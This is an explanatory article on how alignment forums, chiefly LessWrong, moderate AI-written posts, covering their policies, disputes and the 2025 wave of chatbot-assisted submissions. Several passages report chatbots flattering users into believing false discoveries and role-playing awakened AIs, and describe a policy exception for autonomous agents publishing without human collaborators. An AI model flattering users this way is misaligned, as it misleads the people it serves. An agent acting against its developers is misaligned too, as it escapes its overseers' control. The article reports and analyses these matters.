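# AI-written posts on alignment forums and the quality of research discussion

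## How alignment forums publish and filter research writing

AI alignment is the study of how to make advanced AI systems act on the goals and values people want them to have. Researchers in the field discuss much of their work on three public sites: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Since about 2024, these sites have received growing numbers of posts and comments written wholly or partly by language models, which are programs such as Claude or ChatGPT that are trained on large amounts of text and write prose on request. How the sites admit and sort submissions strongly affects whether this writing helps researchers explain their work or fills the sites with text that isn't worth the time it takes to read.

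### Three linked sites

LessWrong is the oldest alignment forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, founded it in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, the habits of reasoning that tend to produce true beliefs and good decisions. He also hoped that better reasoning would help people think about AI. By 2015, activity had dropped to a fraction of its earlier level, according to a history on the EA Forum. A full-time team relaunched the site on new code in late 2017.

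The LessWrong team added the Alignment Forum in 2018. Its operators wrote in an early FAQ that the 50 to 100 people then working in the field had no site for discussion where it was clear what readers already knew. The two sites share a database and user accounts. Anything posted on the Alignment Forum appears automatically on LessWrong, with an omega symbol beside the title. A post made on LessWrong appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator of the Alignment Forum reads it, thinks it belongs there, and promotes it.

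Membership in the AI Alignment Forum is hard to get. In 2021, between 50 and 100 members could post without review, and the operators wrote that working professionally on alignment, even very well, did not guarantee a place. The application form includes a notice that the forum takes very few new members and a suggestion to post on LessWrong instead. One of the operators reproduced its text in a LessWrong discussion, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*. Outsiders can still submit a post directly. They receive a confirmation message, AI Alignment Forum's *AF Non Member Submission Success*, with a promise of a decision within three days. The post is public on LessWrong while they wait.

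The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason and evidence to do the most good, and it covers animal welfare and other causes besides AI. Its connection to LessWrong is looser. It adopted some LessWrong features, including separate votes for valuing a comment and agreeing with it, but the two sites did not share a database when the EA Forum moved to its present design. In *What's changing with the new Forum*, a member of the EA Forum team explained at the time that authors could post links from one site to the other, and that comments would probably always stay separate. A researcher who publishes on both sites therefore gets two discussions, under two sets of moderators.

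### Why researchers post there

The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) makes the fullest case for publishing research on a forum. It argues that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to increase discussion, but that a well-designed forum offers immediate publication, links that anyone can share, and ratings from many readers, which it compares to peer review. It also describes alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not settled on methods or even on how hard the problem was. Half-formed thoughts can be worth posting in such a field, and as a rule of thumb the forum welcomes whatever a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop. The FAQ adds that newcomers would find the field's work in one place and could start contributing sooner.

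The people making this case built the site, and the comparison with peer review holds only in part. A referee agrees to read a whole paper before it is published, while a forum voter chooses what to read after publication and may stop after two paragraphs. The quality of the ratings is therefore limited by how much attention readers give the posts.

Readers come for distillation as well as new results. Distillation rewrites existing research so that others can understand it faster, without adding new results. During the Alignment Forum's test phase, its operators asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale where 3 meant once every month or two and 4 meant once every week or two. Posts that packaged, explained or summarised earlier alignment research scored 3.7, compared with 4.4 for new theoretical research and 4.2 for new machine-learning research.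 The sample was small and made up of enthusiasts, who answered before chatbots could provide summaries. Still, AI drafting looks most promising for distillation, because the results already exist and most of the work is explaining them.

### What happens to a submission

On LessWrong, a newcomer's first post and first comment go to a moderator before anyone else sees them. The moderators check whether the writer knows the site's basic habits of reasoning, such as stating beliefs as probabilities, and whether the post responds to arguments already made there. They also want the main point near the top so they can quickly tell what a long post is about. Posts on AI must meet a higher standard because so many people now come to the site to write about it, according to LessWrong's guide for newcomers.

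After first approving a user, moderators watch the next few submissions before giving fuller approval. Users with fuller approval, whom the site's developers call "approved users", can publish without prior review. The software flags a user for another review if their score falls below zero or several submissions in a row get downvotes.

A moderator who rejects a submission can tick boxes on a form, each of which sends the writer a longer explanation, or can write a message by hand. Since 2023 the public has been able to check these decisions, because rejected posts are published in a separate part of the moderation log, usually with a reason and without the author's username. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains why the moderators chose this policy. They worried that if they approved weak posts and relied on downvotes, many people would still read posts that did them no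 good, and the posts would turn up in search results. They also knew their own judgement was fallible, and if they blocked posts privately, nobody outside the team could see what they had blocked. A writer who disagrees with a decision can message the team, raise the matter in a monthly open thread, or write a post about moderation policy.

The moderators printed a sample of their standard reasons when they opened the section:

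- beginner-level or low-quality writing about AI
- no engagement with earlier discussion of the topic
- missing basics of rationality
- an introduction that does not make the point clear
- confused reasoning
- a cross-post from a personal blog that suits some other audience
- gratuitous offence

None of these is about who or what wrote the text. By about mid-2024, rejected items already showed some signs of chatbots. One post in LessWrong's log presented a "Quantum Web Hypothesis" that its author had developed over two years of "human-AI collaboration". A rejected comment called an article thought-provoking and said its points resonated with ongoing discussions, but added nothing to them. Chatbot replies tend to read this way, though the text alone cannot prove that a chatbot wrote it. Some rejected posts were written without such help, including one that asked which books to take to a desert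 island. Later, a new member who had read the moderators' comments on rejected posts to learn the site's etiquette reported in *A letter to the editor* being surprised by how many were rejected as AI-written or suspected of being so.

Once a post passes review, LessWrong's moderators give it Frontpage status if it is relevant to the site's main interests, will not date quickly, and tries to explain rather than persuade. Other posts stay personal blogposts, which are public but appear in the homepage's list of latest posts only if a reader ticks a box to include them. The EA Forum has a similar division, and its moderators use it as a mild sanction. They tell newcomers in *New start here* that they often move first posts to "personal blog" for breaking one of the site's norms.

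Readers then vote on posts and comments, and the votes give each one a score called karma. An upvote means "I want to see more of this". A user's karma is the sum of the karma on everything they have written, and votes from users with more karma count for more. LessWrong's homepage ranks posts by a formula that balances karma against age, so well-liked posts stay near the top for longer. The software also limits how often heavily downvoted users can post. The Alignment Forum keeps separate karma scores.

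The last step is curation. Each week the LessWrong team picks about three Frontpage posts that it considers especially well written or important and emails them to a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Typically, more than half of them opened the email.

### How much of a post a model writes

"AI writing" covers very different practices. The table below orders them from least to most AI involvement. Its examples come mainly from the policies of the EA Forum (2026) and LessWrong and from readers' comments on those policies. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internal workings of AI models, described the dictation method in a comment on LessWrong's announcement of its 2026 rule.

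| What the model does | Example |
|---|---|
| Research help | A writer asks for statistics on farm-animal laws by country, checks the sources, and writes the post. |
| Feedback | A writer asks how an alignment researcher who works on present-day systems might react to a draft. (The commenter who tried this found the post much better, and had still not published it.) |
| Grammar correction | A non-native speaker asks the model to point out errors, then fixes them. |
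| Cleaned-up dictation | Nanda dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his past writing, and edits what comes out. |
| Heavy rewriting | A non-native speaker lets the model redraft the whole post. |
| Drafting from bullet points | A writer supplies an outline and the model turns it into an essay. |
| Unedited output | Someone asks for an essay on a topic and pastes in the result. |
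| Posting by an autonomous agent | A program that carries out tasks by itself writes the text and clicks the Submit button. |

In the first three rows, a person still chooses the wording. Dictation and heavy rewriting produce AI-edited text, which starts in a person's words and is then changed by a model, lightly or heavily. The last three rows cover AI-written text, where most of the wording comes from the model, regardless of who supplied the ideas. Real cases can fall between these categories. One LessWrong user, unsure how the site's policy applied to them, estimated that Claude accounted for 40 to 50 percent of their thinking process.

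The table is ordered by wording, which is a poor guide to a post's quality. A commenter on the EA Forum's policy pointed out that one person can accept a model's mistaken research and write it up entirely in their own words, while another checks every claim and revises many times with a model to find the clearest phrasing. The forum's moderators seem to agree. Their recommended uses include a writer who works back and forth with a model, from spoken notes to bullet points to an essay and back to bullet points, and ends up with a good post.

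Supporters of AI drafting argue that it can help publish ideas that would otherwise never reach a reader. Some good researchers write slowly or without confidence, and a commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy argued that a long conversation with a model that then does the writing can get their important ideas "out of the drafts folder". Opponents argue that AI drafting shifts work onto readers, because a model makes text almost effortless to produce but doesn't shorten the time a person needs to read it and judge whether it contains anything useful. The EA Forum's moderators report seeing many posts that look like good posts but turn out, on a closer look, to contain no ideas, or a couple of bullet points' worth in a great deal of padding. Such low-signal text offers few ideas or little evidence for the time it takes to read. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a proposal for LessWrong on the website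 of the writer Gwern, would require authors to improve a model's output until it was worth reading before they posted it.

Both claims can be true of different writers, but moderators and voters have to tell those writers apart quickly, and some of the signs they have relied on no longer work. A clear introduction used to be modest evidence that the writer had thought about what they wanted to say, but a language model can now write one for any post.

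### Whose rules apply on the Alignment Forum

LessWrong has had a written policy on AI text since 2025 and now requires authors to put such text in marked blocks, while the EA Forum labels it automatically. The Alignment Forum's FAQ, a later version of which appears as AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, contains no rule on AI writing and refers readers to LessWrong's FAQ for questions about moderation. LessWrong's rules probably govern both sites in practice, since everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum's own filter is its small membership, and an outsider's post is accepted only after a member or an administrator judges that it belongs there.

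## LessWrong's first rule on AI writing

LessWrong's first written rule on AI text dates from 24 March 2025. Gwern had proposed a similar rule in 2024, under which authors would improve AI text before posting it. *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* explains what improving the text involves. If a model drafted the text, the person posting it should check that the references exist and support the claims they are cited for, and fix any errors. If a model edited the person's own text, they should check that the edits made it better. Gwern did not want to ban AI use, and people could still post a chatbot's answer to show what the chatbot would write, as long as they made that clear to readers.

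Gwern describes a comment as a mutual gift, in which the author gives effort and readers give attention because they assume the author tried. Writing a comment should therefore never take much less effort than reading it. Anyone who wants Claude's opinion of a post can ask for it themselves, so pasted chatbot output is worth reading only if somebody has filtered, checked or corrected it. Gwern wanted the site to treat all other pasted output as spam, with downvotes and bans.

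### Moderation before the rule

Moderators were already rejecting posts they suspected chatbots had written, mostly on intuition. In the discussion under *JargonBot Beta Test*, one moderator described a small, regular stream of posts from new users that seemed more likely than not to be partly AI-written. The posts were formulaic and unoriginal, and they imitated academic style. The moderator worried that telling newcomers they hadn't written their own posts would be wrong perhaps one time in three. Online checkers sometimes helped, but the moderator didn't know how reliable they were. One writer, when challenged, said they were not a native English speaker and had used a model to improve their English, which the moderator thought more reasonable than many other uses.

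The LessWrong team was keen on AI help and ran its own experiment, JargonBot. When an author with at least 100 karma saved a draft, a language model picked out terms readers might not know and drafted explanations of them. Readers saw only the explanations the author approved. In the same discussion, a team member called Gwern's proposal roughly right and said it would reflect badly on LessWrong if its authors didn't use models. A critic replied that few people would check AI text as rigorously as Gwern described, and that encouraging AI writing would bring in a flood of unchecked posts. The team member, who like the critic gave no figures, guessed that very few authors were posting model output directly and that practically everyone who used AI help was checking it.

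### What the policy required

The policy that LessWrong adopted in March 2025 let people use AI as a writing or research assistant but told them not to submit unedited or lightly edited output. It set three conditions. The author had to add significant value beyond what the AI produced, the result had to meet a high standard, and the author had to vouch for everything in it. A rough guideline followed:

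- spend at least 1 minute per 50 words, which the moderators considered enough to read the text several times and edit it significantly
- leave out any information that you can't verify, haven't verified or don't understand
- avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant"

The page now also has a note barring first-time writers from using any AI text, so the guideline applies only to established users.

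"Significant value" was the vaguest of these terms. The commenter who favoured talking an idea through with a model and then letting it write asked whether that counted as adding significant value. The commenter cited two posts as good examples, both by Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who had credited Claude with the writing. The policy doesn't settle the question. An author who thinks hard for an hour before prompting a model and then barely changes the output has arguably added a lot of value, but has also submitted lightly edited AI text.

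Moderators relied heavily on the style clause, though it looks like the most superficial part of the policy. One of them explained that they tried to spend only a few minutes on each new user, so judging by style was very useful. A commenter objected that writers could tell the model to avoid the standard style. A moderator replied that this wouldn't be enough, and doubted that any prompt devised in less than half an hour would work.

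Moderators could also apply the clause to comments that readers had upvoted. The user who was unsure how the policy applied to their heavy reliance on Claude offered two of their own comments as a test. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the one written without it had 1. A moderator preferred the one written without Claude. They thought the other comment probably met the other requirements but failed on style, and said it might have received a warning.

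The policy relaxed the quality standard in two situations. Authors could leave AI text unedited if they labelled it, put it in a collapsible section, and made sure the post made sense without it. This suited someone who had researched a question with a chatbot and wanted to share the transcript. Authors could also quote AI output to discuss it, but they had to name the model, describe the prompt, make the quoted text the subject of their analysis, and add something substantive of their own.

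The moderators made no exceptions based on a writer's reasons for using AI. One non-native English speaker, who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL English test, commented that their ideas were all their own but they needed a model to check grammar and technical terms, so the result might look AI-written. A moderator called the situation sad but saw no workable alternative, because moderators would have to investigate each writer's circumstances, and AI-polished prose was often so unpleasant to read that people gave up on it anyway. Another non-native speaker disagreed with the commenter and suggested risking a few grammar mistakes or asking a person to read the draft.

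A ban on polished prose is harder on non-native speakers than on native speakers, but moderators with only a few minutes per submission can't check anyone's test scores. Users who broke the policy could have their posts rejected, receive a warning, or eventually lose their accounts.

### The effort guideline in numbers

Under the guideline, an author needs to spend at least 30 minutes on a 1,500-word post. Reading it at 250 words a minute takes 6 minutes, so the author's minimum equals the combined reading time of five people, while 100 readers spend 10 hours in total.

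That author comfortably passes Gwern's test if their time is compared with a single reader's. In 30 minutes they can read the post three times and have 12 minutes left for editing, though that isn't much if the draft needs real work. They spend far less time than all 100 readers combined, but so do most people who write by hand, including someone who spends six hours on a post.

The calculation is more useful for judging the value of saving the author's time. Suppose a model saves an author five hours but pads the post so each reader needs an extra minute. With 300 readers, the padding takes five hours in total, as much as the author saved. If a post has many readers, AI drafting can therefore take more time from them than it saves the author, even if it makes the post only slightly worse.

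The guideline doesn't measure whether a post is worth reading. An author could pad a draft to 3,000 words and spend the required hour on it without adding an idea. The reading speed is also only an assumption, since people read technical posts more slowly and many abandon a weak post after a paragraph. The guideline is hard to enforce because moderators have no record of how long the author worked on a post.

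### Posts by AI agents

One section of the policy is addressed to autonomous AI agents. In nearly all cases, an agent must work with a person who puts substantial thought, effort and time into the post and vouches for it. The agent may type the text, submit the post and appear as a coauthor, but the primary author must be an existing human account.

The one exception is that an agent may post without a human collaborator if it has information that is not widely known and has carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. It may do so even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. The moderators added that the exception is more likely to apply to an agent that is the only copy of itself, matches or exceeds what most experts think AI can do, and is unknown to the public. An agent that is unsure should contact a moderator.

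This amounts to a whistleblower clause for a secret and very capable AI system. One commenter pointed out that developers might block their agents from reading pages that encourage whistleblowing, and suggested listing an email address, which would be harder to block than a link. Others debated whether an agent should also be allowed to post for the benefit of animals or AI systems.

No case of an agent using the exception appears to be publicly known, and nobody reports one in the discussion under the policy. An agent that tried would probably post from a new account, and a moderator would have to distinguish its post from those of people who wrongly believe they have discovered something profound with a chatbot. One such person seems to have commented in the same discussion, asking how to publish the results of their "symbiosis" with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that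 can match people at most intellectual tasks. Another user replied that a flattering model had probably tricked them.

### Two disputes in autumn 2025

In September 2025 a lawyer posted *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, which was the second most upvoted post of its week. Some proposals for banning AGI define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argued that such a law could take effect only after the damage was done, and that lawmakers should instead ban specific dangerous capabilities, much as nuclear agreements set thresholds in kilograms of plutonium.

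A moderator called Kave commented that the post did not break the letter of the policy. The lawyer had clearly thought about the subject and had probably spent plenty of time per word. But much of the wording seemed to come from a model, which Kave found ironic in an argument for precise definitions. The wording also made the lawyer's references to professional experience harder to trust. As an example, Kave pointed to the claim that, as a lawyer, the author couldn't overstate how badly such definitions fail. Someone typing that sentence may notice that it is stronger than they mean and change it, but someone reading it in a draft written for them is more likely to think it sounds about right.

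The lawyer replied that the ideas and the hyperbole were their own. A model had written the summary at the top and trimmed and edited the rest, partly because someone had once told them their posts were too wordy for LessWrong. The lawyer had heard before that they sounded like ChatGPT.

Other users disagreed about how much the style revealed about AI use. One listed the signs they had noticed, including heavy bolding, unnecessary parentheses, groups of three and punchy sentences built around a colon. The lawyer answered that they had written one of the example sentences without AI. Another user regularly did most of the things on the list. Someone else ran the text through an online detector, which rated about 60 percent of it as AI-written, and one reader considered the post completely fine.

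Kave had commented publicly because the post was so popular. Other authors might take it as a model, and Kave wanted to be able to tell people with rejected posts that this one had been a borderline case. The lawyer asked where the line was between AI writing and AI editing, and pointed to a recent post by another user who had also used AI. Kave hadn't noticed the AI in that post and took this as a sign that it was acceptable. Kave also considered changing the guideline to count only time spent editing the output, and thought the other post would then break it. The number of upvotes and whether the moderator noticed the AI use had therefore affected which author received a public comment. The lawyer decided to stop using AI for editing.

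The second dispute came in November. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argued in *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping* that cheap drones had made much of the alliance's equipment and doctrine obsolete. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, found the post useful but asked Gietelink Oldenziel to put text this close to AI output in labelled, expandable sections in future. He said the moderators would have rejected the post if a new user had submitted it.

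Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the facts and overall structure came from a handwritten draft, and that the model had only helped turn it into flowing prose. He could have spent hours removing every trace of AI style, but that would have defeated the purpose of using AI to save time. By his calculation, the guideline required about 20 minutes for his roughly 1,000 words, and he had spent at least three hours.

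Habryka answered that a model working from a draft adds claims as well as smoothing the prose. It also chooses the qualifiers and logical connections from which readers judge how sure the author is and why. Readers can't tell which of these the author meant. Habryka was happy for people to think through their ideas with AI but wanted them to keep its text separate from their own, and he accepted that this meant "you can't use AI straightforwardly to write your prose". His position is much stricter than the policy's wording, which allowed AI as a writing assistant if the author added enough value.

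Readers of the NATO post were divided too. One strongly downvoted it as indistinguishable from unedited ChatGPT output. Another answered the author's defence of AI writing with a long chatbot-written explanation of why people objected to chatbot writing. Many others ignored the style and debated tanks, air power and the war in Ukraine, which Gietelink Oldenziel took as evidence that only a vocal minority cared how he had written it. The long debate partly supports him, since the post did get people discussing its subject. But one critic listed mistakes that together, in their view, severely overstated the case. Readers could not tell whether the overstatement came from the author's judgement or the model's phrasing, which was the problem Habryka had described.

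### The moderators' verdict

Some users thought the policy was filtering out low-quality posts. A commenter on *A letter to the editor* wrote that nobody really minded skilful AI use and that moderators only wanted to remove low-effort posts. The NATO dispute is hard to reconcile with this, because Habryka objected to a post he had found useful.

When LessWrong announced a new rule in 2026, the moderators wrote that the style clause had made the first one a "de-facto ban on LLM use". They had enforced it "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users", which they blamed on their own choices in setting up the moderation system. A moderator might first see an approved user's AI-assisted post after it had collected upvotes, as happened with the lawyer's post. The new rule requires AI text to be in marked blocks, and the site now automatically rejects posts from both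 new and approved users if they contain too much unmarked AI text.

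## The wave of chatbot-assisted submissions from new users

When LessWrong adopted its first AI policy in March 2025, the moderators said they were receiving more and more posts and comments that looked AI-written. By July they were rejecting such posts every day, and one moderator asked users to write something that might talk the writers out of their theories.

### How many submissions arrived

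The moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform*, his running thread of brief posts, that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about themselves as a case study, saying they had discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. Their evidence was usually a chatbot they had prompted into playing an AI that becomes aware. Another user, RobertM, had made a table of these submissions, which showed a lower average than Raemon's estimate.

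| Period | Volume | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, date not given | under 1 new user a day | RobertM's table |
| June 2025 | about 8 new users a day, and rising | RobertM's table |
| June 2025 | 80 comments in the month, on top of the posts | RobertM, as Raemon reported it |
| July 2025 | 10 to 20 new users a day | Raemon's estimate |
| November 2025 | about a dozen AI-written posts a day | Habryka's estimate, with links to 12 from the previous 12 hours |
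| About March 2026 | "a lot less" of the July 2025 kind, more that resemble research | Raemon's impression |

Raemon was puzzled by the gap. The moderators usually had about 30 new users to process each morning, and sometimes 60. He felt that they rejected more than half, probably more than three quarters, as AI "slop" (low-quality AI text). He suggested that he might be lumping several kinds of user together, and that users piled up because the team often put the job off. His memory may also have inflated the figure a little. Eight months later he recalled it as 15 to 20 a day.

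Even the lowest count implies at least an eightfold rise. But every number in the table depends on a moderator deciding that a post looked AI-written. Nobody appears to have measured and published how much of the text on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum is AI-written, and the EA Forum's moderators gave no number for the padded posts they complained about.

During the NATO dispute, Habryka also estimated that his team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming and rejecting the obviously AI-written posts. For a dozen posts, that is 25 to 75 seconds each, enough to read roughly 100 to 300 words. He asked his critic to imagine spending the hours it would take to find out which of the theories had any merit.

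Part of the reason so many people chose LessWrong is that chatbots recommended it. A user called Stephen spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots, including Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, where to post this kind of material, and all of them suggested LessWrong. This was one person's brief check, and he ran some of it from accounts where he had mentioned LessWrong before. Still, these recommendations mean that LessWrong's numbers can't be scaled up to estimate how common such theories are among chatbot users in general.

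### The wider web

Researchers have measured AI text on the wider web, though mostly with one company's technology. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Pew Research Center collected almost half a million English-language pages from the past five years and ran them through an open version of a detector made by Pangram, which sells AI detection. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10 percent showed significant signs of AI authorship, but many pages in the sample were older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. Pew notes that Dolezal and colleagues also found 35 percent for newly published websites, using a different method and data from the Internet Archive.

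In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4 percent of pages on .com addresses, 4.6 percent on .org, and about 1 percent on .edu and .gov. The .edu and .gov flags may be mostly false positives, since the detector also flagged about 1 percent of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Pangram tried to measure how much AI writing people read, rather than how much is on the web, by asking users of its Chrome extension to share their results, which covered roughly a million posts on five platforms over two months. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reported that about 41 percent of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words were probably fully AI-written. The rate was roughly one in ten for long posts on Substack, a newsletter and essay platform that is probably the closest of the five to LessWrong. *As social networks fill up with AI slop* gives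 the company's overall rates as 13.8 percent of all items and about 26 percent of the long ones.

LinkedIn raises those averages. It accounted for a third of the posts and nearly two thirds of the AI text, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*. By those figures, about 28 percent of items on LinkedIn were AI-written, compared with about 7 percent on the other four platforms combined.

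Pangram benefits commercially from high numbers, and its sample consists of people who installed an AI detector and then opted in. Its chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media, where Pangram used to advertise, that the data gave a lower bound because these people are more likely to mute or block accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but people might also install a detector because their feeds are unusually full of AI text, which would bias the figure upward.

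If Raemon was right that more than half of the morning queue was slop, AI text made up a larger share of new users' submissions to LessWrong than of long posts on LinkedIn. But Pangram counted posts that readers saw, whereas LessWrong's moderators stopped most of the queue before anyone else saw it. No one knows how much AI text got through from established users. Gietelink Oldenziel, defending his NATO post, bet that a large fraction of LessWrong's posts already involved AI help, but he offered no count.

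### What the rejected posts looked like

A page of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from about June 2025 shows the openings of ten rejected posts. The moderators rejected seven for relying on a language model, one because they couldn't tell whether a person had written it, and two as difficult to evaluate "with potential yellow flags".

One author proposed that time has three dimensions (causal linear time, event amplitude and processor breadth) and used them to model thought and computation. Another had built a "Symbolic Cognitive System" on top of chatbots to help with their own reasoning. A third argued that consciousness may be fundamental to reality and might resolve the paradoxes of quantum physics. A fourth had asked a chatbot for a picture of a toasted sandwich four weeks before posting, and had then started asking "why". Another proposed an economy based on responsibility.

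*Is Intelligence a Process Rather Than an Entity?*, another rejected post, is typical of the style. It suggests that intelligence is a flow that emerges from connections and recursion, and introduces "fractal cognition" (patterns of intelligence that recur at every scale from neurons to societies) and "fluid logic" (which adapts and optimises itself through feedback). The opening never explains what anyone would observe if intelligence were a thing rather than a flow, so readers cannot check the claim.

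Some submissions in the log don't fit the pattern. One rejected comment was a short, plain one from somebody who had taught a course on AI safety at Princeton and offered to share the slides. The log doesn't include a reason for the rejection.

### The standard reasons for rejection

By August 2025 the moderators had written several standard explanations for AI-related rejections. They attached three to Deckard's *Why Scaling Creates “Out-of-Nowhere” Jumps* (2025).

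The broadest heading for rejections is "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work". The moderators explained that new users had "inundated" the site with work that was largely model output and mostly below the site's standards. These submissions included conversations that supposedly prove something about the chatbot, and posts that coin new terms for how language models work. The moderators rejected one post in the June log under this heading even though its author had stated at the top that ChatGPT did only editing and summarising and that all the core arguments were the author's own.

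The reason called "LLM sycophancy trap" is about the writer more than the text. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to agree with and praise its user. The moderators wrote that a chatbot has endless patience and enthusiasm for whatever interests the user, which leads the user to overrate the work. They admitted the message was a bit rude and sad. They advised these writers to talk to chatbots less, discuss their ideas with people they knew, and start again with a much smaller question about something other than chatbot conversations or deep physics. They thought a few revisions would not make most of these theories publishable.

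"Insufficient Quality for AI Content" enforces the site's higher standard for posts about AI, whoever wrote them. The moderators recommended trying again with a short post about the writer's best argument and conceded that they didn't have time to review every submission thoroughly.

A separate rejection reason, "Not obviously not Language Model", covers uncertain cases. A writer who had not used a model could message the moderators and try to convince them that they were a real person, but the moderators might still not allow the post.

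One newcomer objected in *A Constructive Newcomer's Reflection* after moderators rejected their first post, mainly because it resembled AI writing. That post was about a mechanism inside language models inspired by human emotion. The newcomer argued that judging posts by style could exclude valuable work before anyone considered its substance, and proposed that writers disclose their AI use and moderators judge the content. Moderators rejected the reflection too, saying it relied on a model. Its prose is smooth and diplomatic, as chatbot prose often is, which may explain the decision but doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote it.

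Newcomers reasonably worry that moderators will reject a good idea, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Because the rejected posts are public, researchers in the relevant fields could read a random sample and count the good ideas. Until they do, the case for quick rejection depends on the moderators' experience that such ideas are very rare.

### Two warnings for the authors

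Two LessWrong users tried to explain to these new users what had happened to them. The first explanation, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, appeared in July 2025 in response to Raemon's request. It addressed people whose chatbot had chosen a name for itself, often "Nova", or had helped them discover a new framework for AI alignment.

Companies first train a chatbot's language model to predict how a text will continue, which makes it very good at inferring things about a writer from small clues. Further training makes it play one consistent character and give replies that people like. Developers can reward correct answers to factual questions, but on vaguer subjects they mostly reward replies that people rate well. If a user asks leading questions about awakening, the model infers that the user would enjoy talking to a newly awakened AI and responds as one.

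The author thought the same thing happens with research. A user who writes like a serious scientist on the verge of a discovery gets the replies that such a scientist's assistant would give in a film. The model praises the idea regardless of its quality, and asking it to be "brutally honest" only makes it attack everything. The author therefore advised people to write up their idea without AI help, starting with a few sentences, and show it to other people. The advice also applied to non-native speakers, except that they could ask a model to correct objective typos.

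eggsyntax's *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025) followed in September, for people who believed they had made a scientific discovery with a chatbot's help. Likely signs were a long conversation, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the field, and words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence". The chatbot might even have told the user that their doubts showed the idea was valid. eggsyntax prescribed three checks:

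1. Take the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, on a new account or with memory and personalisation turned off. Decide beforehand how much the answer will count. Attach a summary without saying whose work it is, and ask whether it is scientifically valid, whether it is new, whether the mathematics is right, and whether the author may have been fooled. Don't take the criticism back to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away.
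2. State a specific hypothesis that makes a numerical prediction, and design an experiment that would show if it were false. Register the prediction and the planned analysis publicly before running the experiment.
3. If the idea survives, write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the data and the earlier checks, and politely ask for feedback.

The two authors disagree about using AI as a judge. The first author thought models were unfit to tell good ideas from bad ones, while eggsyntax made a model's verdict the initial check. A reader tested that check on their own essay, which they described as crank-flavoured and which claimed that ageing extends lifespan. In this small test, whether an author got a warning depended heavily on the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called the essay "excellent and insightful". GPT-5 rated its validity moderate to high and its novelty moderate.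 Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity and 2 for novelty, which the reader thought was closest to their own opinion. eggsyntax agreed that Gemini flattered too easily and planned to stop recommending it.

### Objections from readers

Several readers thought eggsyntax had defined science too narrowly. Charlie Steiner pointed out that scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build equipment, and find simpler explanations for known results. He feared that the intended readers would feel the rules existed only to win an argument against them. He would have asked those readers whether they knew the current state of the field and had worked to make their idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax mostly agreed but kept the rule, because readers who had been fooled would decide that any exception covered them.

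Another reader argued that a theory can be correct and new and still fail because it answers a question no scientist cares about. eggsyntax accepted the point but left it out, since importance is harder to judge than validity. Many of the rejected posts failed far more basic tests. eggsyntax had seen authors add quantities with different units, and gave the joking example of adding a level of "meaningness" to the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

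One commenter doubted that the post had an audience, arguing that anyone skilled enough to do original research would notice if a chatbot had made up the theory. eggsyntax replied that human judges in blind tests had already rated some ideas from language models at least as good as people's, so nobody could rule out a real discovery in advance. The commenter also worried that people who came to the post for help would find its comment section full of criticism.

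At least one intended reader found the warning. In 2026 a commenter described coming across it the year before, while working on a project that matched its list of signs uncomfortably well. They felt "crushed and humiliated", but half-convinced themselves that the warning didn't apply, because their theory was in the tradition of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things) and they believed the AI had only organised their reasoning. They carried on with a constant sense of dread.

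No expert the commenter contacted wrote back, and the commenter didn't want to publish the ideas openly in case the ideas were good. They eventually decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to evaluate it. They didn't report the outcome. The commenter thought warnings like this one could discourage people with sensible ideas but wouldn't have softened it, because the people who most need such a warning are the least likely to accept it.

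The account suggests that a warning can reach its reader and hurt them without settling anything. The author wanted a competent person to look at the theory, and neither a forum post nor a chatbot could provide that. Submitting to a journal shifts the work of reading from moderators to reviewers, and preprint servers, where scientists post papers before review, have also been flooded with submissions.

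### Submissions in 2026

By early 2026 posts about awakened chatbots had become less common, and Raemon was seeing posts that were harder to dismiss. A typical author had spent months working with ChatGPT on experiments that switched off parts of a language model or altered the signals between its layers. The author often admitted having no background in machine learning and claimed to have tried in good faith to check the work. These posts sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether the research in a couple of them was legitimate.

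Later, two new users in one week told him that Claude needed to speak to its creators and had asked for their help in posting on LessWrong. He still thought this was role-play, but he found these users harder to turn away, because they seemed to be trying to do the right thing in a situation out of science fiction. He would take the message more seriously if Claude brought it up unprompted while building somebody's web app. He rejected a suggestion to send such people to a separate site because he expected them to reinforce one another's misunderstandings there.

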